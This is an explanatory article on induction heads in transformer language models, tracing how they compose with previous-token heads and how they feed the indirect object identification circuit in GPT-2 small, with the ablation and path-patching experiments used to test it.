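# Induction heads as components of larger circuits in language models

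## Induction heads, circuits and how their parts are tested

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and attends to whatever followed it, usually to predict the same continuation. If "Dursley" has already followed "Mrs" in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, named these heads and described them in very small models. Researchers have since found them in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and in much larger models. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

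In a full-size model, other components can use, strengthen or cancel an induction head's output. Understanding these interactions requires knowing some terminology, the basic mechanism and a few experimental methods.

### What a transformer computes

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text. Many tokens are whole words, including the space before them, and rarer strings are split into fragments. For example, " Ralph" with its space may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it fits as the next one. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

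Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, between its starting vector and the logits. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the components' outputs. One last matrix, the unembedding, turns this sum into logits. Since that step is linear, apart from a normalisation that researchers usually treat as a fixed rescaling, each logit also splits into a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this term the component's direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

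Each layer has several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, using the same nonlinear function, so only attention heads can move information between positions. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has 12 layers of 12 heads. "Head 5.5" means layer 5, head 5, both counted from zero.

An attention head performs two separable operations. Its QK circuit (for query and key) decides where it attends. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including the current one, and the match between query and key sets the attention score. Its OV circuit (for output and value) decides what it writes once it attends there. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the output at position $i$ is

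$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and the weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. The two matrices do not depend on each other. A head can be very good at finding a certain position and write almost anything on the basis of what it finds there, which matters a good deal for induction heads.

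### Two heads that complete a repeated sequence

After the four tokens "plum river desk plum", a model that continues the repetition should predict "river". A single layer of attention cannot do this by induction, because the score between two positions depends only on what is at those two positions, and nothing at "river" shows that "plum" came just before it. A second head, in an earlier layer, has to put that information there.

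1. The previous-token head attends one position back from wherever it is. At "river" it attends to "plum" and adds to the residual stream a vector that amounts to "plum came before me". At "desk" it leaves a similar record of "river".
2. At the second "plum", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the current token.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head left behind. The key at "river" matches "plum" and the key at "desk" does not, so the attention goes to "river".
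4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the token it attends to: it adds a vector that raises the logit of "river".

If the text continues with "river", the same steps at the new position lead to a prediction of "desk", so the pair of heads can repeat a whole passage token by token. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first position and outputs almost nothing.

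The algebra is short. After the previous-token head has acted, the residual stream at position $j$ contains the extra term $W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$. The induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ therefore contains

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, x_{j-1},$$

which compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the product of the two matrices gives high values for identical tokens, the score peaks exactly where induction requires. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement key composition, or K-composition: the output of one head feeds the keys of another. Heads can also compose through queries or values. In the two-layer model they took apart, which had no MLP layers, the only substantial composition ran from one first-layer head into the keys of some second-layer heads. The weights of those second-layer heads had the matching and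 copying properties that the account predicts.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the same idea by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key one position earlier, $k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$, with the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$ learned in training. This gives a one-layer model the shifted key, which it otherwise cannot build. Ordinary one-layer models gain little from a longer context, but with blended keys they showed the same marked improvement as deeper models. This is good evidence that the shifted key was what ordinary one-layer models lacked.

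These heads do more than the simple rule describes, though. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered only about 65%, and allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points.

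GPT-2 may also have a second route to induction. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's *position*. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there, so the earlier head affects it through its queries. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched GPT-2 small for heads that feed the queries of its induction heads and found no significant effect, at least on the sentences they studied. They found two heads that clearly contribute through the keys, 2.2 and 4.11, both of which attend mainly to the previous token.

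The two-step structure also appears in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". They broke attention scores down into interactions between features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. One group of heads carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally", marking it as a name that follows "Aunt". Other heads, at the second "Aunt", then attended to "Sally" partly because it had features for the name of an aunt or uncle, and copied it. When the researchers removed those features from the keys of the relevant heads (between 3% and 10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts'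 names. These heads match on the category "name of an aunt or uncle" and on names in general, which is looser than the token-for-token match in "plum river desk plum".

### The random-token tests

Reading a mechanism off the weights is practical in a two-layer model and very hard in a large one with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by behaviour. A head qualifies if it shows two properties on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats:

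- Prefix matching: from the current token, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it. This tests the QK circuit.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. This tests the OV circuit.

Testing a head on random tokens rules out the possibility that it relies on common word pairings. In ordinary prose, a head could attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" just because surnames tend to follow titles. English has no such pattern linking "plum" to "river", so a head that attends to "plum" after "river" must be using the earlier part of the sequence.

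To measure prefix matching, the researchers drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged the attention a head gave to the positions an induction head should attend to. To measure copying, they took a head's output on 25 random tokens, converted it directly into logits, and kept only the increases above the average. They then computed what share of the increase, among the tokens in the sample, went to the attended token. The resulting score runs from −1 (the head raises only other tokens) to 1 (it raises only the attended one). Both scores vary by degree, with no clear line between heads that do induction and heads that do not, although some heads score far above chance.

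In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 ranked among the top five of the model's 144 heads for prefix matching, and among the top twenty for their contribution to the correct next token. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores for attending to the previous token. These results show what the four heads do on repeated random tokens, but finding out what they contribute to an English sentence requires looking at the components around them.

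### Circuits and interventions

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The smallest example here has two nodes, the previous-token head and the induction head, and an edge from the output of the first to the keys of the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition but also allows features as nodes. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

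Most of these measurements use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the main wrong answer. If "river" has a logit of 9 and "desk" has a logit of 6, the difference is 3, which makes "river" about twenty times as probable as "desk". A head that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the difference at 3, so the measure picks out components that favor one answer over the other.

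The simplest way to test a component is to remove it and see what changes. Setting its output to zero can do more damage than intended, because later layers may rely on its usual value. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Suppose a head writes 5.5 along some direction when the current token is a repeat and 4.5 when it is new. Zero ablation removes the whole amount, while replacing it with an average of 5 removes only the information about repetition. The reference prompts must vary in the property being tested. If the current token were a repeat in all of them, the average would be 5.5 and the ablation would leave the repetition signal in place.

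Path patching is more selective. It replaces one component's output with its value from a different prompt, but only along chosen connections. To test the connection between the two heads above, researchers run the model on "plum river desk plum" and on "fork river desk plum", then pass the previous-token head's output from the second run only into the induction head's keys in the first. The key at "river" now holds a record of "fork", so attention to "river" should fall, and the drop in the logit for "river" measures how much the connection mattered. The method needs an extra pass through the model, in which researchers hold all other heads at their original outputs and record the resulting input to the receiving head.

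The logit lens reads a provisional prediction from an intermediate layer without intervening in the model. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at that layer, as though the model ended there. If "river" first becomes the top prediction after layer 6, the components up to that layer have already written the answer in a form that the output can use. The lens can miss information in other forms, such as a record that the previous token was "plum", which need not resemble a prediction.

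### Direct and indirect effects

A head can influence the output by more than one route. Its direct effect is what it adds straight to the logits. Its indirect effect is what it changes by way of later components. Ferrando and colleagues show the split for a model with a single layer, where the logits are

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)\,W_U + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{Attn}(x)+x\big)\,W_U + x\,W_U.$$

The attention output feeds into both the unembedding $W_U$ and the MLP layer. Patching it separately on each path measures the two effects. Studies differ slightly in what they count as a direct effect. When Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they block routes through other heads but let the change pass through MLP layers.

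Ablation results depend heavily on which paths through the model an experiment leaves open. In their main ablations, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but forced every later head to keep its original attention pattern. In small models without MLP layers, removing induction heads this way eliminated almost all of the improvement that context brings, which is strong evidence that the heads copy tokens in those models. The same experiment would miss an induction head that affected the output by changing where later heads attend. Kamath and colleagues found that they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect when they froze the attention of the others. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the change.

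The copying test is similarly limited because it measures only a head's direct effect on the output. Olsson and colleagues examined a head in a 40-layer model that scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. On text that repeated the same sentences in English, French and German, the head attended to the word whose translation was due next, but it did not always raise the logit of that translation. They guessed that later layers complete the processing. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small copy on random tokens, but when the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence received a gift, later heads use the output of 5.5 and 6.9 as a signal that one of the names has already appeared, and where.

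## Induction heads in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small

A person who reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" expects the next word to be "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI), because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". One way to solve it is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In GPT-2 small, induction heads help with the second step, which requires detecting that "John" has occurred before.

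Researchers label the positions in such a sentence by their role. IO is "Mary", the name that occurs once. S1 and S2 are the first and second "John" (S for subject), and S1+1 is the token right after S1, here "went". END is the final "to", where the model predicts the answer.

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. That figure compares only the two names. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write its own continuation of 300 similar prompts, and it produced the right name in 79.7% of them. Most of the failures involved the object "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts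 that mentioned it and on only 19 of the other 255. The circuit concerns how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, not how it comes to produce a name at all.

### From "John" to "Mary", position by position

1. At "went" (S1+1), the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John" and leave a record that "John" came just before.
2. At the second "John" (S2), two pairs of heads detect the repetition. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend straight to the first "John". The induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 match the current "John" with the record at "went", and attend to "went". Both pairs write a signal at S2 that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared.
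3. At the final "to" (END), the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to S2 and carry this signal over to END.
4. The name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, also at END, take the signal into their queries. It lowers their attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

An induction head's usual output does not help with this task. Copying from "went" raises the logit of "went" as the token after the second "John", but the sentence continues with "gave". The model must predict "Mary" at END, four tokens after S2, and the output of a head at S2 can reach END only if a later head attends from END to S2. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 can therefore contribute to the choice of "Mary" only through other heads.

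These 13 heads form the main path of the circuit. The full circuit has 26 heads, adding three with more diffuse attention patterns, two negative heads (10.7 and 11.10) that lower the score of the names they attend to, and eight backup name movers that take over the copying when the main name movers are missing.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found these heads in the opposite order, starting at the logits and working back by path patching. For each IOI prompt, they made a second prompt with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats in the second prompt, so a head's output on it lacks the information the task requires.

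The researchers began by measuring the direct effect of each head at END on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, such as "Mary". To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at name tokens through each head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

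The name movers copy whatever name they attend to, so the next question was why they attend to "Mary". The explanation had to lie in their queries at END, because their keys at "Mary" cannot depend on the second "John", which comes later. Patching into these queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

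*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) supports this step with a different method, which transplants the outputs of chosen heads at END from one prompt to another. The smallest set of heads to meet its sufficiency threshold of 0.9 was three of the four S-inhibition heads. No pair scored above 0.466, and no single head above 0.073. Most of the information about which name to avoid thus reaches END through a few heads in layers 7 and 8, and the induction heads' contribution must also pass through them.

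The induction heads appeared at the third step of tracing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, but their output depends on the position of S1, so some earlier head must move that information to S2. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads at S2 with a significant effect. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attended to S1. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attended to S1+1, as induction heads do.

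The researchers then patched into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at S1+1, which led them to the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

### The fuzzy heads

The values of an S-inhibition head determine what it carries from S2 to END. Its keys determine how strongly it attends to S2 in the first place. When Wang and colleagues patched into the keys, they found three further heads that favored the correct name: 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10. They called these heads fuzzy because of their attention patterns:

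- Head 5.8 attends from S2 to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first one in the text, but the weight is below 0.1.
- Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and also to tokens before S1.
- Head 0.10 attends to S1 and, to a lesser extent, to the tokens in between.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the three heads amplify the signal from the cleaner heads by making the S-inhibition heads attend to it more, but they did not test this further. The cleaner duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, also affect the keys, but their effect through the keys works against the correct name.

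Later work often drops the distinction. A reference list in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) and three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0). Wang and colleagues group them the same way when they remove heads by class.

### How well the circuit accounts for the behaviour

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads at the positions where the circuit uses them, mean-ablated the other heads, and left the MLP layers intact. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it, a property they call faithfulness.

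The figure depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the proposed circuit is a set of connections, but the original test kept or removed whole heads, so every connection among the 26 heads stayed open, including those that the explanation does not mention. When they kept only the listed connections, the circuit typically produced well over 100% of the model's logit difference. Replacing activations with values from a single other prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average (mean ablation).

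Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The 87% is therefore an average over prompts where the circuit overshoots and prompts where it falls short. It is better evidence that the circuit contains the right heads than that it connects them correctly.

A smaller circuit of the 13 main heads, without the fuzzy, negative and backup heads, does just as well on this measure. Wang and colleagues found that its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Faithfulness therefore cannot settle which heads the model uses. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either one is enough, a circuit with just one of them would reproduce the behaviour perfectly but leave out half the mechanism.

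Completeness is a stricter test. It removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares what is left. If $F$ is the mean logit difference, the incompleteness score is

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|,$$

and it should be small for every choice of $K$. There are far too many choices to check them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the scores were small. They then searched greedily for the worst case, adding to $K$ one head at a time from a random selection. This produced scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

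The four sets listed from this search all mix several classes, and each contains at least one induction head and one previous-token head. The smallest consists of 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 and the negative head 10.7. $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ differ only in whether the heads outside the circuit are working, so with some of the induction pathway gone, those other heads can change the logit difference by almost as much as the entire behaviour, and the explanation does not describe what they do.

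### What removing one class shows

Wang and colleagues also removed classes of heads from the isolated circuit, and several of the drops are large:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 0.24 |

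Removing a class of heads shows how much the circuit depends on that class while the others are in place. Removing the induction heads lowers the result by 2.13 out of 3.10, or about two thirds, and removing the duplicate-token heads lowers it by four fifths. These drops add up to about 150%, so they can't be portions of a total.

The low incompleteness scores for whole classes suggest that removing one class has a similar effect in the circuit and in the full model. The greedy search shows that we can't assume this once heads from several classes are missing. It is reasonable to say that the intact GPT-2 small needs its induction heads for this task, but there is no support for the stronger claim that these heads always contribute the same amount, regardless of which other heads are switched off.

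Small drops are also hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trace such compensation to an opposing influence already present before the ablation. They report this for seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit.

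Heads within a class differ in importance. With 5.5 as the only induction head left, the logit difference is 2.12, and with only 6.9 left it is 1.46. Among the duplicate-token heads, the fuzzy head 0.10 alone gives 1.66, while the cleaner 3.0 alone gives 1.05, so a diffuse attention pattern does not indicate how much a head matters. The effects of the fuzzy induction heads are clearer when the two negative heads are removed. The logit difference is then 4.07, and removing 5.9 lowers it by 0.74, while removing 5.8 lowers it by 0.24.

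### Induction heads and duplicate-token heads compared

Both kinds of head respond to a token that has occurred before, and in IOI both feed the values of the S-inhibition heads. The difference lies in what they compare. For a current token at position $i$ and an earlier position $j$, the term that matters in a duplicate-token head's attention score is

$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, x_j,$$

which is high when the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are the same. The corresponding term for an induction head uses the previous-token head's record of $x_{j-1}$ in place of $x_j$, so it is high when the token at $i$ is the same as the one *before* $j$. The rest follows from this shift by one position.

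| | Duplicate-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the current token with | the token at each earlier position | the token before each earlier position |
| Attends from S2 to | S1 ("John") | S1+1 ("went") |
| Needs from earlier layers | nothing beyond the token itself | the record left by a previous-token head |
| Earliest layer where it can work | 0 | 1 |
| Token available for copying | the current token again | the token that followed last time |

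Of the two kinds of head, only the induction head finds the next token in repeated text. After "plum river desk plum", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "plum", which does not reveal that "river" comes next. In an IOI sentence, the token after the first "John" is irrelevant. The circuit uses only the position of the first "John" and the fact that the name is repeated. Attention to the first "John" (S1) or to the token after it (S1+1) gives the same information, so in this sense the two kinds of head are redundant.

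The circuit needs both induction heads and duplicate-token heads, since removing either kind lowers its logit difference by more than two thirds. A plausible explanation, not yet shown directly, is that their signals add up at S2 and that half the signal is too weak to turn the name movers away from "John", because the softmax in attention does not respond in proportion to its input. The induction heads also depend on the previous-token heads, and removing those lowers the circuit's logit difference to 1.31, close to the 0.97 that remains without the induction heads. The duplicate-token heads do not need the previous-token heads' output, and head 0.1 runs before any previous-token head in the circuit.

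Wang and colleagues said that they had left out some checks of both mechanisms at the level of the weights. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, later supplied part of this evidence. They measured how strongly the output matrix $W_1$ of one head feeds an input matrix $W_2$ of another with the score

$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F},$$

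where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the overall size of a matrix. For whole heads the scores were too noisy to use. They then split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction. Two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 turned out to feed the S-inhibition heads far more than its others do, and on random tokens the same two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. The connection from the S-inhibition heads to name mover 9.9 was similarly concentrated.

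The connection from previous-token head 4.11 to the keys of induction head 5.5 showed no such standout component, though path patching still supports the connection. Information about the previous token may well need many more dimensions than a signal about repetition, because it has to distinguish between thousands of possible tokens. Still, the weights provide weaker evidence for the induction route than for the duplicate-token route.

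Duplicate-token heads and induction heads work in parallel in GPT-2 small, at least on IOI sentences, but in other models a duplicate-token head may be part of induction itself. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, studied OLMoE, an open model with about 1 billion active parameters. Its head 3.15 attends to earlier copies of the current token and never showed the attention pattern of an induction head at any stage of training that Xu examined. Zeroing the head's output lowered the model's accuracy on an artificial induction task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for randomly chosen heads in the same layer. Xu concludes that finding the earlier occurrence is a step in the model's induction circuit. This would fit the second route to induction described by Olsson and colleagues, which uses the position of the earlier occurrence. The ablation shows that head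 3.15 matters for the task, but not that its output takes this route.

### Why random tokens do not settle a head's role

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were classified as induction heads partly because of their behaviour on repeated random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns that this behavioural definition is easy to mistake for the mechanistic one from two-layer models. The random-token tests don't show how a head produces its result or what else it does.

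Four heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit rank in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads for both prefix matching and copying: the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. All four are induction heads by the behavioural definition, but in an IOI sentence the two pairs act at different positions and perform different functions.

In the example sentence, the name movers do not follow the induction rule. The token at END, "to", occurred earlier in "went to the store", so a head following the rule would attend from END to "the" and predict "the" again. The name movers mostly attend to "Mary" instead. On repeated random tokens, there are no names to choose between, and repeating the earlier sequence is one of the few strategies that still helps prediction. The essay suggests that some heads with more complicated roles fall back on induction when nothing else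 in the text is useful. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that most of the name movers and backup name movers also raised the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.

The random-token tests can also miss relevant heads. Head 0.10 does not stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens. In ordinary web text it attends mostly to the current token, but when that token is a name that has already occurred, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Its contribution to IOI would be hard to guess from a test without names. In a reply below the essay, its author describes a different measure, which replaces the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and records how much worse the model's predictions become. Some heads in GPT-2 small were sensitive to context by this measure despite low scores on the induction tests.

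Heads 5.5 and 6.9 partly fit the mechanistic definition of an induction head. In IOI sentences they attend to S1+1, and they depend on the previous-token heads through their keys, so their QK circuits do what the two-layer account predicts. But the circuit uses the signal they produce at S2 about the earlier "John", not the copying that defines the other half of an induction head. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the two heads produce that signal by attending to "went".

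## The signal the induction heads send: position rather than name

Copying "went" would not help GPT-2 small choose between "Mary" and "John", but the residual stream at "went" also contains the previous-token heads' record of "John", whatever earlier layers have added about the surrounding phrase, and a position embedding (a learned vector for the token's place in the text, which GPT-2 adds to the token's starting vector). The OV circuit of head 5.5 could carry any of this to S2.

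To find out what later heads use, Wang and colleagues examined the output of the S-inhibition heads, which attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. They distinguished two kinds of information that could turn a name mover away from "John":

- The token signal is the identity of the repeated name. It makes a name mover avoid "John" wherever "John" stands.
- The position signal is the place where the repeated name first stood. It makes a name mover avoid that place, whatever name is there.

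In an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals lead away from the same word, so measuring them separately requires prompts in which they conflict.

### Setting the two signals against each other

The researchers ran GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt, replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a second prompt, and let the rest of the model run as normal. The second prompt kept the template but rearranged or replaced the names. The position signal can be original or inverted, and the token signal can be original, inverted or unrelated to either name. An inverted signal picks out "Mary" instead of "John". The table shows the six combinations for the example sentence. The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the last column gives values from a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results.

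| Names in the second prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Peter … Peter | unrelated | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Peter and Anna … Peter | unrelated | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
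| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

With unrelated names, the S-inhibition heads carry no information about "John", yet 69% of the logit difference remains. The model still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" when only the token signal is inverted, but inverting only the position signal reverses this, even though the S-inhibition heads still carry the right name.

The formula is

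$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for unrelated names. With unrelated names and the original position, it gives 2.31, close to the measured 2.45. With both signals inverted, it gives −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30, against −3.16. It does worst when only the token signal is inverted: 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32, which is 0.45 too low. Wang and colleagues put the average error at 7% of the baseline.

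Every measured value is higher than the formula's value. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would bring it within about 0.17 of the measured value in all six cells. The two signals therefore add up almost exactly, on top of a small preference for "Mary" that does not depend on what the S-inhibition heads write. Other heads that still process the original sentence could produce this preference, though nobody has traced it.

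### Where each signal comes from

The position signal comes from the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of both kinds of head from sentences with an altered position signal, and this reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place reduced it by less than 8% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Because they patched both kinds of head together, the experiment does not show how much of the signal each kind supplies.

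The token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads mostly by another route. The simplest candidate is S2 itself, because the word there is "John" and a head that attends to it can pick up the name directly.

The meaning of "position" was less clear. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. The signal therefore doesn't depend on how far into the text the first "John" appears. They expected the signal to be mainly the distance between S1 and S2, but said they had no complete answer.

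Swapping the two names cannot show which feature of a name's position the signal encodes, because the swap changes several at once. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the first "John" is the second name in the sentence, it follows "and", and it is two tokens closer to S2 than "Mary" is. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", all three facts are reversed. Any one of them would be enough to tell the two names apart.

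### Before or after "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, varied these properties separately. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 small. Then, on IOI prompts, they removed the features of layer 5, which contains head 5.5, one at a time. Removing any one of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. Judging by the texts that activate them most, all three respond to a repeated token whose earlier occurrence stood before or after "and".

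This led Kissane and colleagues to conclude that the position signal is the side of "and" on which the repeated name first stood. They tested the idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from two kinds of altered prompt:

- One kind had different names, filler text such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and more filler between S1 and S2, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference.
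- The other kind changed only "and" to "alongside". The model retained 43%.

On this scale, 0% is the result of setting the same outputs to zero.

The 93% result rules out absolute position and the distance between S1 and S2 as the main information these layers contribute. The 43% result counts against a general label such as "second name in the sentence", which should survive a change of conjunction. But 43% is well above zero, so the word "and" is probably not the whole signal. The model may treat "alongside", which also joins two names, as a weaker equivalent. The duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 kept their original outputs in both tests, so the percentages describe what layers 5 and 6 add at S2, which is only part of the position signal.

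Kissane and colleagues could not trace the signal any further with the autoencoders. When they replaced a layer's real attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the logit difference stayed about the same for layers 1 to 6 but dropped noticeably for layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads.

### Finding a channel in the weights

Another approach starts from the weights of the two heads that communicate. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but a single head can read from and write to at most 64 of them. Merullo and colleagues split a head's OV matrix into its 64 components with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

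$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Component $k$ reads along the direction $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. If one or two components feed a later head far more strongly than the others do, the two heads share a low-dimensional channel, and the weights show which directions it uses.

Component 2 of S-inhibition head 8.6 feeds the queries of name mover 9.9 at five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. The clearest channel into the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small is a two-component one from duplicate-token head 3.0. Merullo and colleagues give an example with an induction head from another small model, Pythia-160m, where the head strongly feeds the values of an S-inhibition head's main component.

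They then intervened on these channels and measured how much more attention 9.9 pays to the correct name than to S1. This gap is about 0.7 in the intact model. Deleting the best-connected component of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the gap by 7% to 14%, but made little difference for 7.3. When they kept only the best-connected component of each S-inhibition head, the gap was still about 0.3. Keeping only each head's largest component, regardless of its connection to 9.9, left a gap of just 0.04. One direction per head therefore carries much of the signal, but clearly not all of it.

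To test what the direction encodes, Merullo and colleagues ran a steering experiment in which they replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one fixed vector, so that the head could no longer pass on anything about the sentence. They used 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. Moving the output one way along the vector's direction made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way made it attend less to the second, regardless of which name was repeated. This channel therefore carries a name's place in the order, first or second, with no information about which names are in the sentence.

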